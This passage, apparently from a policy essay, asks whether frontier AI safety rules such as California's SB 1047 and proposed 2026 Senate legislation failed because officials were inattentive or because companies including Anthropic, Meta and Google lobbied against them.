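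*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found little connection between a side's resources and its success. Sides that wanted to keep existing policy had an advantage, since policy had not changed on about 60% of the issues four years later. Companies opposing a new frontier rule start with that advantage.

### Replies on the companies' behalf

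*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that many people who gave the warnings, including many signatories of the May 2023 statement, had no company to protect. Bristow and colleagues record the critics' reply that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests without intending to. The critics may be right, but in saying this they accept that the warnings had other sources, so a company's motives can't explain why the warnings exist.

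Some developers have backed binding laws. Anthropic gave SB 1047 cautious support and endorsed SB 53. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, publicly supported SB 1047, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says that after SB 53 the company pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and helped Illinois pass what he considers the country's strongest law. His latest proposals include mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve themselves. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

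The strongest reply is that companies that gave no warnings also lobbied against frontier rules. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Andreessen Horowitz. Google, whose AI chief had signed, also opposed it. A company's business interests predict its lobbying better than its warnings do. If nobody had mentioned extinction, these companies would presumably still have opposed a law that let California stop a release, though without the warnings there might have been no bill.

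### Telling the two explanations apart

Limited attention and lobbying should affect proposals differently. If officials are too busy, a proposal should lapse with no hearing and hardly any letters, because nobody needs to oppose it. If companies are responsible, a proposal should get wide notice and then lose the provisions they complained about, or fail at a late stage where they have access to whoever decides.

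A rule that fails after months of publicity counts against divided attention as the explanation, but a rule that fails unnoticed could be the result of either divided attention or lobbying. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies are most powerful on matters the public ignores. OpenAI's white paper, for example, stayed out of the news for nine months. Other causes can also matter, since the Commerce Department's reporting rule stalled because of an election.

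SB 1047 clearly supports the lobbying explanation. It was one of the most heavily reported state bills of 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Its sponsor had already removed provisions that Anthropic objected to, and companies kept pressing Newsom to reject it. He might have vetoed it without any lobbying, for the reasons he gave. But he shared the industry's worry about harming innovation, and the bill he signed a year later left out the power to stop a release, which the companies had disliked.

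The 2026 Senate talks also don't fit the idea of neglect. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a closed-door session on AI risk that Bernie Sanders was arranging with Geoffrey Hinton, and House Democrats' plans for a select committee with subpoena power. With that much interest, senators were unlikely to overlook a bill on catastrophic risk. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), relaying anonymous sources from the Washington newsletter Punchbowl, reports that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

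That looks like a company blocking a rule that had already drawn wide attention, but the report doesn't explain what the disagreements were about. Anthropic may have found the government's powers too strong, as its own draft suggests, in which case its lobbying would have weakened frontier oversight. Or it may have found the override of state laws too broad, as its public statements suggest, in which case it would have been lobbying to protect that oversight. The White House had also been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so a bill that satisfied Anthropic might still have failed.

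Attention still matters, though more among voters than among officials. Data center companies complained about the electricity bills too, but voters were angry enough that Congress passed a law pairing new charges with the faster permits the industry wanted. The main thing Congress can offer AI companies in exchange for frontier rules is an override of state laws, and many of the people who most want frontier rules reject that trade.
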